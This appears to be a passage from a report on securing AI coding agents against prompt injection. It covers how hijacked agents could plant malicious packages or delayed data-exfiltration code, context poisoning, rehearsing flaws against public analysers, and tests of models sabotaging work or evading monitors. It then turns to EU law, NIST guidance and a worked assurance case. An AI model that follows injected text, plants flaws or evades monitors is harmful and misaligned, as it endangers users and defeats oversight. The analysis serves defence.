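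None of these findings gives a catch rate, for people or for models. A team can estimate its own by having two reviewers examine the same changes separately. Suppose one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 of them are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's flaws, which suggests that they find about half of all flaws, so the total is about

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the two reviewers found 25 flaws, so about five are still in the code. This estimate assumes that the reviewers miss flaws independently. If the flaws that are hard for one to find are also hard for the other, more than five remain. This is likely when both reviewers are built on the same model.

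### Flaws that leave as accepted changes

A sandbox limits what the agent does while it works, but the agent's patch is meant to leave it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe how a hijacked agent could exploit this. If it can't install a malicious package, it can add the package to the code and wait for the developer to install it. If it can't send data to an outside server, it can write code that sends it later. The malicious code then runs on the developer's machine or in the finished product, with whatever access those have.

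Let s be the chance that a patch contains a planted flaw, and let cᵢ be the chance that check i catches the flaw after the earlier checks have missed it. The chance that the flaw ships is

s × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × … × (1 − cₙ)

The sandbox affects this formula only by lowering s, when it keeps planted text from reaching the agent. It doesn't lower s against a context-poisoning attack like XOXO, because the renamed variable is in the project that the agent has to read.

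The attacker can also reduce some of the cᵢ to zero. Anyone can run a public project's tests and the popular analysers, so an attacker can try flaws against them in advance and use only one that passes. Štorek and colleagues' search for vulnerabilities did this with functional tests, counting only programs that passed. Private security tests and a reviewer who asks what is missing are harder to prepare for, but they too find only what somebody thought to look for.

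Some flaws will ship, so least privilege is worth applying to the product as well as to the agent. The search page can use a database account that can read only the product list. A visitor who exploits an unsafe query then gets only the product list, which the page already shows to everyone. A page that searches customers' orders can't be limited this way, so a team should spend most of its review time on pages like that.

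## Standards, legal duties and the assurance case

A team that keeps credentials away from its agent and reviews every patch may still not know whether it has done enough. To find out, someone has to write down criteria for "enough" that another person could check.

### From a goal to a requirement

"The agent must resist prompt injection" is only a goal. Nobody could test it, because it leaves open who is attacking, how many tries they get and how often the agent may fail. To turn it into a requirement, a company needs a threat model, a measure, a threshold, evidence and someone answerable for the result. Here is an invented example for an agent that fixes bugs reported in public issues:

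| Element | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Threat model | A stranger who can write issues and comments, knows the agent's prompt and can rehearse 200 times on a copy |
| Measure | The share of test scenarios in which the agent does something forbidden at least once, published with its task-completion rate |
| Threshold | At most 20% |
| Evidence | A test by people who didn't build the agent, on scenarios its developer hasn't seen, at 95% confidence |
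| Someone answerable | The head of engineering, who can switch the agent off |

A 20% failure rate sounds terrible, but whether it is acceptable depends on how many hostile issues arrive and what happens after a hijack. Let N be the number of issues a year, q the share that are hostile, p the chance that a hostile issue hijacks the agent, and h the chance that a hijack then does harm despite the harness and the code checks. If the company will accept T harmful hijacks a year, then

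p ≤ T / (N × q × h)

Suppose 5,000 issues arrive each year and 1 in 1,000 is hostile, so the assistant sees five hostile issues a year. The harness and the checks stop 90% of hijacks from doing harm, and the company accepts one harmful hijack every ten years. Then p, the chance that a hostile issue hijacks the assistant, can be at most 0.1 / (5 × 0.1), or 20%. If the harness and the checks stopped nothing, the limit would be 2%.

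A measured attack success rate below the limit may not be enough to show that the limit is met. In Anthropic's coding test, the automated attacker succeeded in 4 of 40 scenarios against Opus 5 with probes on. That is 10%, half the 20% limit, but with so few scenarios the true rate could be as high as about 21%, so the test narrowly fails to show that the limit is met. The test also used Anthropic's scenarios instead of the company's own.

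Who runs the test also matters. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence such infrastructure, but did not think the risk was significant in this case. A buyer who pays for an independent test doesn't have to rely on that judgement.

The person accountable for the agent also has to be able to find out what it did. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* points out that agents often use shared or borrowed credentials, which make it impossible to tell what acted, for whom and with what authority. Giving the agent its own account solves part of this problem.

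### What the law requires

Two EU laws come closest to making any of this compulsory. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers most software and connected hardware on the EU market. Its main duties fall on the manufacturer, the company that markets the product under its own name. A coding assistant that people install, such as an editor extension or a command-line program, would normally count as a product under the Act. The manufacturer must assess its security risks, ship it with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and fix new ones for a support period of normally at least five years. Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027.

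The duty to report started earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product, or of a severe incident affecting the product's security, must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72. The tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace seven weeks later would probably have counted as a severe incident, because the Act includes incidents that can lead to malicious code running on users' systems.

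A company that only uses a coding assistant is also a manufacturer under the EU Cyber Resilience Act if it sells the resulting software in the EU. The Act makes no exception for code that an AI wrote. The company must exercise due diligence over third-party components, including packages that its agent picked. A planted flaw that nobody has discovered doesn't breach the ban on known vulnerabilities. But the Act also requires regular security tests, and a company that never looked for such flaws would struggle to show that it had met that duty. The Act doesn't cover software that a company writes only for its own use, or most volunteer open-source projects.

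The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, explicitly requires adversarial robustness in high-risk AI systems. Under Article 15, these systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour, including through poisoned training data, poisoned models and inputs designed to make a model fail. But the Act defines "high-risk" mainly by a list of uses in areas such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Writing code isn't on the list, so an ordinary coding assistant falls outside Article 15 however much damage it could do, though a company that used one to score job applicants might bring it within scope. The high-risk duties have also not started to apply.

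Article 55 of the same Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk" to test the model adversarially, document the tests and reduce the systemic risks they reveal. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which probably covers the largest models behind coding agents. This duty has applied since August 2025. It concerns large-scale harms and sets no pass mark for prompt injection, so a developer could plausibly comply without reporting how the model behaves in a coding harness. Companies that only use the model have no duty under Article 55.

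A coding assistant's maker is legally required to manage risk, fix vulnerabilities and report incidents, but neither law sets a maximum attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts in which the assistant follows an attacker's instructions.

### What the guidance recommends

In the United States, the main documents come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and are voluntary outside government. Its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) describes general practices for building secure software. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* lists version 1.1 as final. Booth, Ogata and colleagues released a revised draft, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, for comment in December 2025.

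The framework's AI profile, SP 800-218A, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), was finalised in July 2024. It divides the work among the producer of a model, the producer of a system built on it, and the organisation that acquires the system. Its recommendations include modelling threats, checking training data for poisoning, testing models adversarially, and retesting them after they are retrained or new data sources are added. It also recommends deciding in advance when to stop using a model or return to an earlier version.

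These cover most of the parts of a requirement, but the profile sets no thresholds. Booth and colleagues call it a starting point and expect each organisation to adapt it. They also don't distinguish between human-written and AI-generated code, assuming that someone should check all code for vulnerabilities before use. That is a sound rule for ordinary insecure code, but it assumes the checks work equally well on flaws an attacker has chosen to get past them.

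The profile covers building a model and integrating it into other software, but not running the finished system. A buyer can fill some of the gap by contract. Booth and colleagues suggest an agreement that assigns responsibility for each task and specifies how each party will attest that it has done its tasks. Once signed, the agreement makes the voluntary advice binding on the parties.

NIST's work on agents is newer and mostly unfinished. In January 2026 it asked the public how to assess and improve agent security, as FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* reports. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) followed in February with more questions, such as how AI agents differ from other software agents. NIST received more than 600 responses, and in October it published ten design tenets based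 partly on them. According to Biometric Update, the tenets say that each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, minimal and temporary access, and a record that the agent can't alter. NIST concedes that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten.

NIST also plans "overlays", which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists single agents and groups of agents among the proposed subjects, but the only outline released so far is for predictive AI. (Since September 2026, an executive order has had federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

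In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent oversteps its limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that these "control incidents" involve actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. An action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, so a hijacked coding agent falls outside the main definition, which a company could easily miss. The distinction is useful for finding out whether a model misbehaved on its own. Many of the practices, such as being able to shut an agent down quickly, would also help with a hijacked agent, but a company still needs to cover hijacking in its ordinary cybersecurity plan.

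Other bodies have published advice closer to daily work with coding assistants. The table includes OWASP's 2026 list of risks (the Top 10 for Agentic Applications), a 2025 guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), and 2024 guidance from the French and German cyber agencies. It also includes joint guidance from five countries, which Edwards (2026) summarises in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*.

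| Advice | For the tool's maker | For the company using it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OWASP's 2026 list | Design against ten risks, including hijacked goals, poisoned context and unexpected code execution | Review its own set-up against the same ten |
| OpenSSF's guide to assistant instructions | Little | Give the assistant specific security rules, and remain responsible for the code |
| French and German agencies | Little | Analyse the risks before adopting a tool, check what it writes, and expand quality assurance as output grows |
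| US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand | Design and develop agents securely, and manage third-party components | Deploy agents in stages, reassess them as threats change, and make someone accountable |

The five countries wrote their guidance for critical infrastructure and defence, but their advice to start small suits any company. None of these documents sets a pass mark either, so a company that wants one has to set its own and justify it. NHI Management Group's *Why do coding agents increase the risk of prompt injection* notes that there is no universal standard for how tightly to restrict a coding agent. Some teams let agents only read a repository, while others let them write but require approval to merge.

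### An assurance case for the issue-fixing agent

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated setting. The example below uses the invented numbers from earlier and covers one project with 5,000 public issues a year. The attackers are strangers who can write only issues and comments.

| Part | Claim | Evidence | What would void it |
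| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole system | Strangers' issues cause at most one harmful event in ten years | The three claims below, and a count of hostile issues | More than five hostile issues a year |
| Model | A hostile issue hijacks the agent at most 20% of the time | An adaptive test on unseen scenarios, some of which aim to plant flaws | A new model version, prompt or tool, or a new kind of attack that works |
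| Harness | A hijacked agent can change only one branch and can't reach a credential | A test in which a script takes the model's place and tries every forbidden action | Any change to permissions, caches, credentials or permitted addresses |
| Released code | Checks catch at least 90% of planted flaws | Harmless test flaws that the team slips into patches without telling reviewers | New checks or reviewers, or many more patches per reviewer |

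If all three lower claims hold, the expected number of harmful events is 5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1 a year, as the top claim requires. The harness claim doesn't appear as a number because it is meant to hold every time. If it holds, a hijacked agent can do lasting harm only through the code it proposes, and the third claim covers that.

The harness test can be run with a script instead of a model. The script issues the forbidden commands, as a completely hijacked agent would, so the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker is. An engineer can rerun the test after each change to the settings. It would have exposed the shared cache at Cline if the forbidden actions had included writing to the cache.

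The claim about released code takes more work to support. If reviewers and tools catch 29 planted flaws in a row, the team can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of similar flaws. If they miss one, the team needs more trials to reach the same confidence. The test flaws must resemble what an attacker would plant, such as a missing check. Someone must remove every test flaw before release.

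This case isn't ready to sign. Opus 5's published result doesn't quite support the model claim, even if Anthropic's scenarios resemble this project's issues. The multiplication also assumes independence, but an attacker good enough to hijack the agent may also be good at hiding flaws.

The weakest number is the five hostile issues a year, because an attacker can file as many as they like. An attacker who files 50 would be expected to hijack the agent ten times and get one flaw into a release. To defend against this, the team can have a person take over as soon as anyone spots a hostile issue, and suspend the assurance case until they know how many more there are.

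The assurance case doesn't cover attackers who are contributors with commit rights, or vulnerabilities that the agent writes with no attacker involved. The second omission is serious because frontier agents left most of their working programs vulnerable on Wu and colleagues' difficult tasks. A company would need a separate claim for these ordinary flaws, with evidence of how often the agent's code is both secure and functional.

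The conditions in the last column should take effect automatically. A model's maker may update the model without changing its name, so the harness should request a fixed version and stop if that version isn't available. Until someone has repeated the tests on the new version, the agent could go back to suggesting labels for issues, which can do little harm.

Companies have begun to publish conditions of this kind for other risks. VentureBeat describes a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, and listed what would overturn its conclusion. One condition was a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious task without alerting an automated monitor. Opus 4.6 scored 18%. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to explain away a bad result when a release is due. VentureBeat advises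 buyers to ask every vendor for equivalent conditions.

### The argument for a model-level requirement

A company could try to drop the model claim and rely entirely on the harness and the checks. The argument against doing so has four premises:

1. Containment doesn't stop flawed code from shipping.
2. Checks miss some flaws.
3. Whether hostile text becomes a flaw in the code depends partly on the model.
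4. The model's developer can measure its resistance and improve it.

If all four are true, a more resistant model leads to fewer shipped flaws, so a company has reason to require resistance from its supplier.

The first premise is well supported, because a patch is meant to leave the sandbox and an agent that fixes public issues can't avoid reading hostile text.

There is direct evidence for the second. In an example from Tessa and colleagues, a model steered by SVEN produced a program that loads a login token in a way that lets an attacker run code. Bandit and GPT-4o flagged it, but CodeQL reported no vulnerabilities because it stopped tracking the attacker's data inside a block of error-handling code. A team that used all three tools would have caught this flaw, but an attacker can also test an attack against all three in advance.

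The third premise is also well supported, though most of the evidence comes from older models. In the XOXO experiments, the same kind of attack led some models to write vulnerable code more than twice as often as others.

The fourth premise holds for hijacking, since Opus 5 resisted far more attacks in Anthropic's coding test than Opus 4.8, the model one generation earlier. The premise is much less certain for context poisoning, because retraining did not stop XOXO and nobody has published a comparable test on current agents. A company can therefore reasonably set a limit on hijacking now. It can ask its supplier to measure and publish a rate for context poisoning, but it has little basis for choosing a limit.

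A better model would help the invented project considerably. If hostile issues hijacked its agent 5% of the time instead of 20%, the checks would need to catch only 60% of planted flaws instead of 90%. The team could demonstrate that rate if the checks caught 6 test flaws in a row, instead of 29. Reviewers who catch 60% of flaws are also much easier to find.

### Objections to the requirement

One objection is that no model can meet such a requirement. The security researcher Bruce Schneier writes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that preventing prompt injection "is impossible in the general case". A commenter on the post replies that the paper behind this claim concerns jailbreaks, and that models with a different architecture might separate instructions from data. The point about the paper is fair, but nobody has built a model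 that resists every injection, so a requirement for complete prevention would be useless today even if complete prevention is possible in principle.

A requirement can allow some attacks to succeed. The example limits how often a particular kind of attacker succeeds within 200 tries, and Schneier on Security also acknowledges that developers are getting much better at blocking injection in specific cases. Schneier's objection does mean that the company can't rely on the model to prevent an outcome that must never happen, so the model requirement suits harms that the company can tolerate occasionally. If a publishing key must never be stolen, for example, the company has to keep it out of the agent's reach.

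A second objection is that developers will tune their models to the test, as has happened in research on secure code. Tessa and colleagues warn that training a model to satisfy an analyser teaches it patterns that pass the analyser's checks but may have little to do with security. They describe HexaCoder, which uses CodeQL to produce its training examples, and whose developers admit that some of the code labelled secure may no longer do its original job. They also report that SVEN's score fell from 71.91% to 29.14% when the CodeGuard+ team required the code to work as well as pass the security check.

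Better test design removes much of this problem. The tester can keep the scenarios secret, replace them regularly, let attackers adapt to the model under test and count only tasks that the agent completes. The tester also needs to limit the number of attempts. A model whose true failure rate is exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence, but its developer would have a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 tries. Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the scenarios are fair, though a trusted tester could reduce this drawback by publishing each set after retiring it.

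Developers can tune a model to pass a narrow test, which is a reason to distrust such a test, but having no pass threshold is worse. Without one, a developer can look at all the results and then choose whichever looks best, which is easier than training a model to pass.

The third objection, and the hardest to answer, is that duties belong on the whole system, because people suffer harm from products and not from models in isolation. Biometric Update quotes NIST as saying that "guardrails alone are insufficient". A model also has no single failure rate. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 failed 200 times out of 200 in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen with thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Attackers who had 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A law that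 required "model robustness" without naming the harness would leave it unclear which of these figures counted.

The main legal duty should stay with the company that sells the product, as it does under the Cyber Resilience Act. That company chooses the harness that runs the model, decides who may file issues and approves the release. But it can't retrain a model it rents, and it may not learn that the model has changed. It also can't use a model's general ability to judge its resistance to attack, since the two were only weakly related in Gray Swan's competition.

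Only the model's developer can supply the missing evidence, so it makes sense for the buyer to require it by contract. The developer would report how often attacks succeed in a named coding harness, both on a single attempt and over many, along with the share of tasks completed. It would repeat the test for each new version and give customers notice before switching them to it. The buyer would then test the complete agent on its own project, because the developer's figures can't show how the model will behave with that project's tools and issues.
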